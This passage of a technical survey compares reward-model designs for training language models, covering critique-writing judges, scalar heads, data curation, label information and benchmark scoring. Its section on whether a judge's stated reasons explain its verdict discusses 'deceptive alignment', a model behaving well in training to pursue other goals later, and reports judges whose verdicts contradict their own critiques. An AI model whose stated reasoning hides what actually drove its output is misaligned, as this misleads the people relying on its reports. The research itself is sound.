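Telling the model the right choice and asking it to justify it gives a critique for every pair, even the ones the judge would get wrong. Judges trained this way matched the DPO-trained judge on held-out pairs but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench, which tests other kinds of prompts. After training on critiques from GPT-4, a stronger model, the Llama judge scored only 62.9% on UltraFeedback, but two more rounds of training on its own critiques raised its score to 71.7%. Mahan and colleagues suspect that a model learns badly from reasoning unlike its own.

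Zhang and colleagues had more success with plain fine-tuning, on maths problems with definite answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the training critiques while looking at a reference solution, which made errors easier to find, and the researchers discarded critiques that reached the wrong verdict. They left the reference out of the judge's input, so the judge had to learn to find errors without it. Training on several critiques of each solution helped further, presumably because mistakes in one critique are less likely to recur in the others.

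### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

In reinforcement learning, the judge trains on new critiques that it writes as it improves, rather than on a fixed collection. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, an example of the full training loop.

Each training example contains a prompt, one or more responses and a label. For several responses, the label identifies the best one, and for a single response it gives the correct grade. The judge first writes principles for this particular case, such as "suits a ten-year-old" for the question about the blue sky. It then writes a critique based on the principles and gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10. A program extracts the scores and computes the judge's reward:

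$$\hat r=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the best response has the highest score, with no tie,}\\ +1 & \text{if there is one response and its score equals the label,}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the label favours response A, the judge receives a reward of +1 for scoring A and B 8 and 5, or 6 and 5, respectively. It receives −1 for scoring both 7. The reward doesn't depend directly on the principles or the critique.

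The judge writes several outputs for the same example, and GRPO compares them. Each output's advantage, which determines how much training reinforces it, is

$$A_i=\frac{\hat r_i-\text{mean}(\hat r)}{\text{standard deviation}(\hat r)}.$$

If three of four outputs are right, they each get an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. Training raises the probability of every token in the three right outputs, including their principles and critiques, and lowers it for tokens in the wrong one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the advantages are zero and the judge learns nothing from the example. A larger KL penalty than usual keeps the outputs in the expected format.

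Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the judge on its own successful outputs, leaving out examples it always got right. For some examples, the team also showed the judge which response was best, but found that it then sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. In the 2025 tests, reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning still raised the average over four benchmarks from 66.1% to 68.7%, compared with 69.9% for the full method. Removing the principles lowered the full method's result to 67.5%.

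Other judges from 2025 are trained in a similar way. J1 also uses GRPO and rewards verdicts that stay the same when the two responses are swapped. RM-R1 is first trained to imitate reasoning from stronger models. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) lists 2025 RewardBench scores of 93.3% for the 70-billion-parameter J1, trained on 22,000 examples, and 91.4% for the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1, trained on 73,000.

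A reward for consistency can have no effect. Raychev and colleagues gave correct verdicts an extra point if most of the judge's verdicts were right in both orders. This could change a group's rewards from 1, 1, 1 and 0 to 2, 2, 2 and 0. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages are still 0.58 and −1.73. They report this and don't credit the bonus with any of their gains.

### Training a pointwise judge on comparisons

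Comparison labels don't include a grade for each response, which makes them awkward for training a judge that grades one response at a time. CE-RM solves this by grading the two responses separately and then comparing the grades. Its 4-billion-parameter judge first writes a list of criteria from the prompt alone, then uses that list to grade each response from 0 to 10 in half-point steps.

During training, the judge writes four lists of criteria for each prompt and uses each list to evaluate the chosen response twice and the rejected response twice. Suppose that under one list the chosen response is graded 7 and 8 and the rejected one 6 and 7.5. The chosen response has the higher grade in three of the four possible comparisons, so the list gets a reward of 0.75. For the chosen response, the evaluation that gave an 8 gets a reward of 1 because 8 is above both of the rejected response's grades,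 while the one that gave a 7 gets 0.5 because 7 is above only the 6. For the rejected response, the evaluation that gave a 6 gets 1 because 6 is below both of the chosen response's grades, and the one that gave a 7.5 gets 0.5 because 7.5 is below only the 8. GRPO compares lists of criteria only with other lists, and evaluations only with other evaluations of the same response.

A judge that writes its criteria before reading any response can hold all responses to the same standard. Hu and colleagues tested this by prompting Qwen3-Max, without training it, on RM-Bench, a test of subtle errors and misleading style that has six responses per prompt. Accuracy was 79.8% with direct grading, 81.5% when the model wrote new criteria for each response, and 83.0% when it used one list of criteria for all six. On RewardBench, which has two responses per prompt, the three methods scored within 0.6 points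 of each other.

The training set has only about 5,700 pairs. Hu and colleagues started with a public set of 80,000, selected pairs that a small model often judged wrongly, and kept only those that Qwen3-Max judged correctly and consistently under at least one list of criteria. This filtering leaves difficult pairs whose labels a stronger model confirms, but it may also exclude pairs on which human preferences differ from Qwen3-Max's.

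### Accuracy against a scalar head

Mahan and colleagues trained several kinds of reward model from the same Llama model on the same data. After training on UltraFeedback, the Bradley-Terry model, the one-token judge and the DPO-trained judge were about equally accurate on held-out pairs. On RewardBench, the DPO-trained judge scored 81.9%, the one-token judge scored 78.9%, and the Bradley-Terry model scored lower than both.

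The gap was far larger after training on UltraInteract, a dataset of maths, code and logic problems. These are the 2024 results:

| Model | Held-out UltraInteract pairs | RewardBench reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no training | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Bradley-Terry | about 94% | below 50% |
| One-token judge | about 94% | 70.8% |
| Judge trained with DPO on critiques | 90.2% | 87.2% |

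The Bradley-Terry model fitted its own dataset better than the critique-writing judge did, but it performed below chance on reasoning questions from another benchmark. Outside reasoning, training on critiques lowered the judge's score from 78.0% to 75.0%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained rival designs, starting from Gemma-2-27B and using as much of DeepSeek-GRM's data as each design allowed. PPE and RMB are other collections of reward model tests. PPE Preference measures agreement with people's choices, and PPE Correctness uses questions with checkable answers. The figures are from April 2025.

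| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Pairwise preference model | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| Critique followed by a scalar head | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one verdict | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

DeepSeek-GRM leads the Bradley-Terry model by 1.3 points on average, but only because it scores higher on RewardBench and RMB. It trails by 3.6 points on human preferences and by 6.9 on checkable answers.

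Written critiques look more useful when the test is harder than the training data. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers on grade-school maths and used them to pick the best of 32 solutions to other problems. The verifier that wrote critiques beat the scalar classifier by 0.5 points on elementary mathematics (91.1% against 90.6%), 3.1 on college mathematics (56.1% against 53.0%) and 3.5 on abstract algebra (53.5% against 50.0%).

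### More verdicts and what they cost

A judge can write several critiques and combine their verdicts, which wouldn't help a scalar head because it gives the same score every time. DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores from its outputs. The team also trained a scalar model to predict whether a critique leads to the right answer, and used it to discard the worse half of the outputs. CE-RM averages its grades. Each accuracy in the table is an average over that judge's own set of benchmarks, so the table shows gains but can't be used to rank the judges.

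| Judge | 1 verdict | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM (2025) | 67.9 | – | – | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM with filtering (2025) | – | – | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| CE-RM (2026) | 77.4 | 79.2 | 80.2 | – | – |

Voting over 32 verdicts adds only about one point to DeepSeek-GRM's best single-verdict setting, in which the model always writes its most probable next token and reaches 69.9%. The 3.1-point gain is larger because it is measured from 67.9%, the result for one randomly sampled verdict.

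Gains from voting level off because more votes can't correct a consistent mistake. If a judge is right about a pair 70% of the time, the majority of five independent verdicts is right 84% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. With more votes, accuracy approaches the share of pairs on which the judge is right more often than wrong.

Some of the improvement comes from breaking ties. Hu and colleagues saw the clearest gains on the three benchmarks that don't handle ties explicitly. Training also makes individual grades more consistent. Across four gradings with new criteria each time, the variance of their judge's grades fell from 1.42 to 0.44 after training.

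Suppose a critique is 500 tokens long and a policy in training produces 16 responses to each prompt. A scalar head scores the 16 responses without generating any text. A pointwise judge generates 8,000 tokens for one verdict on each response and 256,000 for 32 verdicts on each. Going from 8 verdicts to 32 raises the total per response from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, and it improved DeepSeek-GRM's score by 0.4 points without filtering. CE-RM saves some tokens by sharing its criteria across responses, and DeepSeek-GRM does so by scoring several responses in one output.

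Liu, Wang and colleagues found that 32 verdicts from their 27-billion-parameter judge roughly matched one verdict from a version built on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. The smaller judge needs less memory, but its 32 verdicts take over 20 times as much computation, assuming critiques of equal length, because DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token.

For policy training, Raychev and colleagues used one critique for each order of a pair, because 5 or 16 votes helped only modestly. For high-volume work, Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest cascades, in which a cheap model handles most responses and passes the rest to an expensive one.

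### Whether reasoning improves judgement

A judge that reasons often has a newer base model and uses more computation than the scalar head it beats, so its higher score can't be credited to reasoning alone. The base model matters a lot. On PPE Correctness, CE-RM scored 69.7% in 2026 with 4 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8% in 2025 with 27 billion. Both write principles or criteria and then a critique, and both were trained with reinforcement learning. The most likely explanation for the gap is CE-RM's base model, a 2025 version of Qwen3, although the training data also differ. Liu, Xu and colleagues also report that a model's ability to solve maths and coding problems correlates closely with its ability to judge answers to them.

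Extra computation explains part of Mahan and colleagues' results, because their judges voted 32 times. After UltraFeedback training, voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench. Without voting, the critique-writing judge would have scored about 78%, no better than the judge that answers with one token. After UltraInteract training, voting added 4.9 points, far too little to explain the 16-point lead on reasoning questions.

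Training can also make reasoning unnecessary on familiar data. Before training, Mahan and colleagues' model was 52.3% accurate on UltraFeedback when it had to answer at once and 67.8% when it reasoned and voted. After training, the one-token judge was as accurate as the one that reasoned. Reasoning also made little difference in DeepSeek's baselines on a broader mix of tasks, where writing a critique before applying a scalar head changed the average by only 0.1 points. Very long reasoning didn't help either. On 300 RewardBench questions, DeepSeek-R1 did worse than a 236-billion-parameter judge that the team had only fine-tuned on critiques.

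The strongest evidence for having a judge reason before scoring comes from unfamiliar problems with checkable answers. On college mathematics, Zhang and colleagues' verifier could beat the scalar classifier with a single critique, so the gain didn't depend on voting over several critiques. In one example, a solution applied a 20% discount to one $10 streaming service, although the problem involved two services at $10 each. The scalar classifier gave the solution a 0.999 chance of being correct. The verifier calculated the discounted total as $16 instead of $8 in its critique, and scored the solution 0.0015.

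Raychev and colleagues found that judges of creative writing were also more accurate when they reasoned, on held-out story pairs and at all five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning and the one-token judges by fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Policies trained against the reasoning judges also usually turned out worse. None of these studies gave a one-token judge the same extra computation in another form, such as meaningless filler text, so some of the benefit may come from the computation and not from what the critique says.

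### Whether the stated reasons explain the verdict

A critique can reach the right verdict without giving a good reason for it. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared judges' reasons with those of human experts. GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into separate points, and another model counted how many of those points appeared among the judge's top five reasons.

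In one example, a user wanted adverts for a game called "Tips", with a limit of 100. The experts preferred response B because response A left out the name, exceeded 100 characters and used hashtags, though they noted that B had also missed part of the brief. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, but o3's critique contained three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini's contained none and praised B's emoji and its heading, which claimed to respect the limit. Across 19 models, the best recovered only about 40% of the experts' points.

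When training rewarded only the verdict, the share of expert points that the judge recovered fell from 25.1% to 21.1% on general prompts and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. This is expected, because a correct verdict gets the same reward whether the judge checked carefully or guessed.

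The Qwen team then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for the reasons:

$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{verdict correct}]\times\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k}P_k\,m_k,$$

where $|H|$ is the number of expert points, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. With four expert points, matches in first and second place earn 0.50, while matches in first and third place earn 0.42. The judge therefore gains by putting its best reasons first.

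Recovery of expert points rose to 37.2% on general prompts and 25.3% on creative writing. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with checkable answers, a 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose to 79.1%, from 70.0% when the reward covered only the verdict. The experts' explanations contain much more information than a label, so the gain may come from richer training data as much as from sounder reasoning. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to care about the critiques, finding that how often a judge's reasons support its correct verdicts helps predict RLHF results beyond what accuracy predicts.

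A count of recovered points can reward padding unless the number of reasons is limited. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a measure that also counts the claims that don't match:

$$F_1=\frac{2M}{a+h},$$

where $M$ is the number of matches (with partial credit), $a$ the number of claims in the critique and $h$ the number of points on the human checklist. A critique that matches four of five human points scores 0.80 if it makes five claims and 0.53 if it makes ten.

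Wang, Liu and colleagues call correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually means that a model behaves well in training to pursue other goals later, which their experiments don't show. Their measure also tests whether a judge's reasons resemble people's, not whether those reasons produced the verdict. A judge could reach its verdict another way and then write the same reasons an expert would.

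Some evidence suggests that a judge's verdict may not follow from its stated reasons. When the Qwen team rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own critique. Position bias is similar evidence from ordinary use. If swapping two responses changes the verdict, their order influenced it, and a critique that discusses only the responses' merits omits that influence.

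## How much training data each family needs

Information theory measures what a label reveals in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose a rater picks the better of two responses with probability $p$, and each response had an even chance of being the better one. The choice then carries

$$1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about which is better. At 75% reliability this is 0.19 bit, and it would be less if one response had started as the favourite. A rating on a five-step scale can carry up to $\log_2 5=2.32$ bits, if all five grades are equally common and the rater makes no mistakes.

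Noise shrinks that advantage quickly. If a rater gives the right grade half the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random, the rating carries 0.32 bit. If the rater is right only 35% of the time, it carries 0.09 bit, less than half as much as the comparison. Real raters are usually off by only one grade when they are wrong, which preserves more information, but their grades also partly reflect how strict they are.

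Noise matters just as much for comparisons. A choice that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits of information, about as much as eighteen choices that are each right 60% of the time and carry 0.03 bits. Raters can also record how strongly they prefer a response. With six options, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, a comparison can carry up to 2.58 bits.

### People compare more reliably than they grade

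Since two grades determine a comparison, ratings might seem at least as informative as comparisons of the same items. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, found that this fails for human judgements. They gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people per task. Some workers gave a number for each item, and others chose between pairs. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets. These are four of the tasks:

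| Task | Error, direct comparison | Error, converted numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Direct comparison had the lower error and took less time in all seven tasks. The researchers attribute this to people comparing two items without first grading each one. The last two tasks in the table have no correct answers, so their error figures measure disagreement between workers. These tasks are the closest to judging chatbot responses, and their differences in error are small, at 5 and 2 percentage points. The times cover a whole task, and workers give fewer answers when comparing than when grading, so the times don't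 show how long one label takes. Reading long responses takes much of the time in either format.

Shah and colleagues also worked out how the error shrinks with more labels. With $n$ ratings spread evenly over $d$ items, the best achievable squared error per item is $d\sigma_c^2/n$, where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the noise in a rating. For comparisons, the error lies between two constants times $d\sigma_o^2/n$, where $\sigma_o$ is the noise in a comparison. Doubling the number of labels therefore helps both formats equally, and which one is better depends on the noise. The constants are too loose to give a useful threshold, since they guarantee that comparisons are more accurate only if $\sigma_o$ is less than about a ninth of $\sigma_c$. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise.

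### Grades and comparisons of the same responses

HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, October 2024) is the closest thing to a matched test for reward models. The raters who graded each pair of responses for HelpSteer2 also marked which one they preferred on the six-option scale and wrote a short justification. They could not declare a tie but could reject both responses as invalid.

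Three to five people labelled most pairs. For each pair, the team averaged the three most similar scores and rounded the result. It dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three scores differed by more than two points, and another 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.49 to 0.88.

All the trained models in the table started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

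| Model | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness grades | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, standard loss | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, strength as a margin | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, loss scaled by strength | 92.7% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, started from the regression model | 93.7% |
| Judge trained on written justifications | 88.1% |
| Pairwise preference model, trained on the choice alone | 90.0% |
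| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a judge, no further training | 84.0% |

Regression beat the standard Bradley-Terry loss by 1.5 points, but scaling that loss by preference strength closed most of the gap. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little if training uses everything the raters recorded.

Combining the two kinds of label also helps, although preference strength and the difference in helpfulness grades have a correlation of 0.90. A scaled Bradley-Terry model trained in a second stage, starting from the regression model, scored 93.7%. Using comparisons derived from the grades for the second stage gave 92.9%, no better than regression alone. The improvement therefore depended on asking raters to compare the responses directly. Extrapolating the weights further in the direction they moved during the second stage raised the score to 94.1%.

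Training in the opposite order, with Bradley-Terry first and regression second, gave only 92.2%, probably because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed range. The final model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was about equally likely to be chosen or rejected. If regression towards grades of 0 to 4 starts from such scores, the initial squared errors can exceed 1,000.

Filtering the data also helped. Keeping the pairs with wide disagreement lowered the model's RewardBench score from 93.7% to 92.7%, and also using every rater's choice, instead of only the three most similar, lowered it further to 92.3%. This suggests that cleaner labels are better than more labels, but RewardBench has a single right answer for every pair, so it doesn't measure whether a model has learned where people disagree.

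The team then used the reward model that scored 94.1% to train policies, again starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. REINFORCE, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt, raised the win rate on Arena-Hard from 55.7% to 85.0%. PPO reached 58.6%, and DPO, which used the comparisons without the reward model, reached at most 52.9%. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rates were 57.6% for REINFORCE, 43.8% for PPO and at most 41.1% for DPO, compared with 38.1% for the starting model.

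These runs show that the combined model works as a training signal, but the team didn't train policies with the regression model or the plain Bradley-Terry model for comparison. The DPO runs compare the two sources of labels. Training on direct comparisons gave win rates of 40.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 52.8% on Arena-Hard, while training on comparisons derived from grades gave 32.6% and 47.7%, both below the starting model.

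### What the matched test leaves open

The test used only one dataset size, so it can't show which family learns fastest from a few hundred labels or gains most from a million. The regression models also trained on more data, with two passes over grades for about 20,000 responses, while the Bradley-Terry models trained for one pass on pairs containing about 13,500 responses. More passes made the Bradley-Terry models overfit.

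The team also chose each model's learning rate and checkpoint by RewardBench score, which inflates the results, especially for designs with more variants to choose from. With 2,985 test examples, each score has a sampling error of about half a point, so regression's 0.3-point lead over scaled Bradley-Terry is weak evidence that it is better. The same people graded the responses just before comparing them, so the grades may have influenced the comparisons, and raters who only compare might label differently. The team evaluated its DPO models only as policies, so the results don't cover implicit DPO rewards.

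The low-scoring judges were trained to imitate the raters' free-form justifications. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead trained judges by reinforcement learning, using the older comparisons and a new set more than four times as large. The new set covers science, code and 13 languages besides English. The comparison counts in the table include ties, which the team left out of Bradley-Terry training.

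| Training comparisons | Bradley-Terry, RM-Bench | Judge, RM-Bench | Bradley-Terry, JudgeBench | Judge, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference (9,125) | 77.3% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 72.0% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual part (8,063) | 82.4% | 84.2% | 69.4% | 72.3% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, all (40,476) | 78.5% | 82.7% | 68.9% | 75.1% |

The judge now leads on the older comparisons, reversing the 2024 result. But it started from a 49-billion-parameter model with reasoning training, while the Bradley-Terry model started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so we can't attribute the gap to the difference in family alone.

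Choosing the right fifth of the training data helped more than quadrupling the amount. On RM-Bench, the Bradley-Terry model and the LLM judge both did better when trained on 8,063 multilingual comparisons than on all 40,476. In many of the benchmark's harder pairs, the worse response is longer or more heavily formatted. When the researchers replaced a concise wrong response with a longer wrong one, accuracy fell by 25 points for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the English parts of the data and by 6 for one trained on the multilingual part. On JudgeBench, the judge scored 3 points higher with the full set than with the older data, which was about a quarter of the size, while the Bradley-Terry model's score hardly changed.

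### Selecting 80,000 pairs and curating 26 million

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) selected about 82,000 pairs from about 378,000 in public datasets. Most came from Magpie, a collection in which language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. The team ranked these pairs by the average ArmoRM score of their two responses, then kept the top 30% in mathematics and in code and the top 10% elsewhere. From a safety dataset, it kept only adversarial examples that an earlier version of the reward model already ranked correctly, because using all of them hurt general accuracy more than it improved safety.

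The team trained Bradley-Terry models on the selected pairs, on the original 378,000, and on a mixture of about 700,000 pairs that Dong and colleagues had assembled. These are the RewardBench scores:

| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000, Dong and colleagues' mixture | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| 378,000, before selection | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| 82,000, after selection | 92.5% | 93.8% |

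Most of the improvement over the largest set came from using different sources. Selection added 0.7 and 1.2 points while removing more than three quarters of the pairs. About 5,000 of the selected prompts overlapped with RewardBench, but removing the affected pairs raised the scores to 93.1% and 94.3%, so the overlap doesn't explain the result.

The models depend on more than 82,000 judgements. People labelled only about 14,000 of the pairs, while almost 60,000 were labelled by ArmoRM, a regression model that was trained on further ratings by people and GPT-4. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these pairs therefore partly copies ArmoRM.

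*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) went to the other extreme, starting with 40 million pairs from public sources and keeping 26 million. The new models still use the standard Bradley-Terry loss. For models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score over seven benchmarks rose from 69.1% in the first generation to 85.8% in the second.

In an experiment with an early version of the collection, adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs produced a model no better than one trained on the small initial set alone. Accuracy kept rising when curated pairs were added instead, and about 290,000 of them were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

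The curation process directs human effort to the reward model's mistakes. People verify a set of pairs, and the current reward model predicts which response is preferred in each. For every pair it gets wrong, the system retrieves up to eight similar unverified pairs. When the model gives the correct choice a probability $p$ above 0.5, the system retrieves at most $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, which is one pair for a probability of 0.9 and four for 0.6. Language models then label the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples in their prompts.

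In a test of a single round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points. Adding human-labelled examples to their instructions brought a further 0.9, and human filtering improved the initial model by 2.3. A separate test varied what the human annotators had to work with:

| What annotators could use | Gain over the initial model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 points |
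| Also notes on the task and the qualities to look for | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines, code execution and help from language models | 3.2 points |

Comparisons made with these tools contributed eight times as much as comparisons made by reading alone. This fits the calculation that a label's information rises steeply with its reliability. By the same formula, a label that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, provided someone knows to reverse it. The project reversed the labels on pairs from the discarded 14 million, and adding these pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average to 88.6%.

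### Learning curves for comparisons

An early formula for returns to data comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For Bradley-Terry models trained on helpfulness comparisons,

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 0.72+0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}}+0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about 1 percentage point and doubling the model's size adds about half a point. A gain of 5 points from data alone takes 28 times as many comparisons. The formula didn't carry over to comparisons of summaries, where accuracy changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion.

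Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, extended the curve to 15 million comparisons, using votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange as labels. They trained Bradley-Terry models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the benefit of more data depended on the test:

- On responses with planted errors or irrelevant content, the loss fell as a power law at every model size, so each doubling of the data reduced it by a similar proportion.
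- On questions with checkable answers, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on every test and the smallest on none. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two tests and got worse on some harder ones.
- On the preferences of chatbot users, trained raters and GPT-4, no model improved steadily with more data.

Style explains part of this. Early in training, the model ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the preferred answer was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter one. More training slowly raised the second figure and left the first unchanged, so the model became less dependent on length, which lowers its score on tests whose labels favour long answers. After correction for style, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the preference tests, but more data still didn't improve the results. This limit may be specific to forum votes rather than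 comparisons in general, since Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model improved from 62.2% to 77.3% between its two generations on the same test of chatbot users' choices.

Forum votes can also reduce the number of purpose-made labels a project needs. In one study, researchers trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three preference datasets, with and without first training them on forum data.

| Preference dataset | Planted errors, without / with | Reasoning, without / with | Chatbot users' choices, without / with |
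|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 78.9% / 86.6% | 88.0% / 96.4% | 63.3% / 64.9% |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 81.7% / 82.9% | 92.4% / 95.4% | 63.2% / 63.9% |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 83.4% / 85.7% | 95.9% / 96.8% | 66.2% / 66.8% |

A reward model trained first on forum votes and then on 7,000 pairs did better on planted errors and reasoning than one trained on 800,000 pairs without the forum votes. The model trained on 800,000 pairs was still better at predicting chatbot users' choices. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) also moves most of the learning to an earlier stage, in which reward models learn to tell policies apart, and reports scaling laws for this method.

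An implicit DPO reward learns from the same comparisons as a Bradley-Terry model, with the same form of loss, so it gets no more information from each label. Its sensitivity to wording suggests that the comparisons need to cover more ways of phrasing an answer.

For regression models, the clearest evidence is the 22.7-point gain from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2 described earlier, which came with half as many rated responses. HelpSteer has four responses to each of about 10,000 prompts, while HelpSteer2 has two per prompt for about the same number of prompts.

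### How few labels a trained judge uses

*CDRRM* (2026) studies judges that receive a written rubric for each pair of responses, with a separate model writing the rubrics. It reports that the judge improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples, with no further gain up to 20,000. The average score was 85.6 when the rubric-writing model had 1,000 training examples and 86.0 when it had 12,000. The paper attributes this to the rubric, which already states what separates the two responses and so leaves the judge less to learn.

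Other judges use similar amounts, such as 5,700 pairs for CE-RM and 22,000 for J1. The training method can matter more than the number of labels. Raychev and colleagues used about 21,800 pairs of stories. Their 4-billion-parameter judge reached 64.7% accuracy when trained to imitate the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model, and 83.2% when trained with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the judge wrote eight critiques for each ordering of a pair, so one label could correct many lines of reasoning.

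Pairwise preference models may also be more accurate than scalar models trained on the same labels when the test data differs from the training data. *GRAM* (2025) found that a scalar model was more accurate on familiar kinds of data and a generative one on unfamiliar kinds. In a similar comparison, *RRC* trained both types on one labelled dataset using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the generative model ranked responses better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. But only the generative model could learn from the human-written reasons in that dataset, so it had more information from the same number of pairs.

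### The labels behind a judge that needs none

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 84.0% on RewardBench without any training as a judge, but it relied on training its developer had already done. Pre-training on text gives a model the knowledge to recognise a factual error, and preference training shapes its verdicts. *Skywork-Reward* reports that Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2's preference training on about 1.5 million public comparisons and 1.4 million of its own. A developer who prompts the resulting chat model as a judge benefits from those comparisons without collecting any.

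A judge's earlier training also affects how much it can learn from new labels. Wang, Zeng and colleagues tried and failed to train a judge from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the same approach worked only after they switched to a model that had learned to reason before answering. Scalar models also benefit from earlier training. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues got better reward models from the Instruct version of Llama-3.1-70B than from the version with only pre-training.

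A prompted judge still needs labeled comparisons to check its accuracy. Estimating an accuracy of about 80% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 700 comparisons. The labels have to be reliable, because if 16% are wrong, a judge that always picks the better response will appear only 84% accurate.

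## Benchmark results across the families

A benchmark can test any reward model that can be made to choose between the responses in a set of labelled comparisons. It compares the models' choices because their raw outputs, which may be scalar scores, log-ratios, probabilities or written critiques, have no common unit. How the benchmark turns those outputs into choices can change the result.

### Making each family choose

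Bradley-Terry and regression models are the simplest to benchmark. The model scores each response separately and succeeds if the better one gets the higher score. Exact ties are rare because the scores have many possible values.

An implicit DPO reward works the same way if the tester has the right reference model. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, scored 14 DPO models with and without their reference models. Leaving out the reference model lowered every model's average score, by 4.5 to 18.0 points. Safety accuracy fell by 10 to 49 points, while reasoning accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points and once rose by 13.7. This fits the earlier finding that DPO scorers for mathematics often work without a reference model. Using a similar but wrong reference model reduced accuracy to about chance.

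Some developers don't document which reference model they used. Three Qwen chat models scored 25 to 36 points higher on easy chat questions without a reference model, possibly because the benchmark had paired them with the wrong one.

A pairwise preference model needs no conversion when there are two responses, and the tester can average its results over the two orders. With four responses, comparing every pair in both orders takes twelve passes, and the tester needs a rule for picking a winner, such as the highest average win rate.

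For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested each LLM judge in two ways. In one, the judge saw four responses and picked the best. In the other, it graded each response separately from 1 to 10. Ties for the top grade were common. A judge got half a point if the correct response tied with one other, and a quarter of a point if all four tied. The published result for each judge is the better of its two scores, which gives judges a second attempt that scalar models don't get.

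### RewardBench and the DPO models

The research institute Ai2 released RewardBench in 2024 as the first general benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, in four sections:

- Chat mostly pairs answers from strong and weak models.
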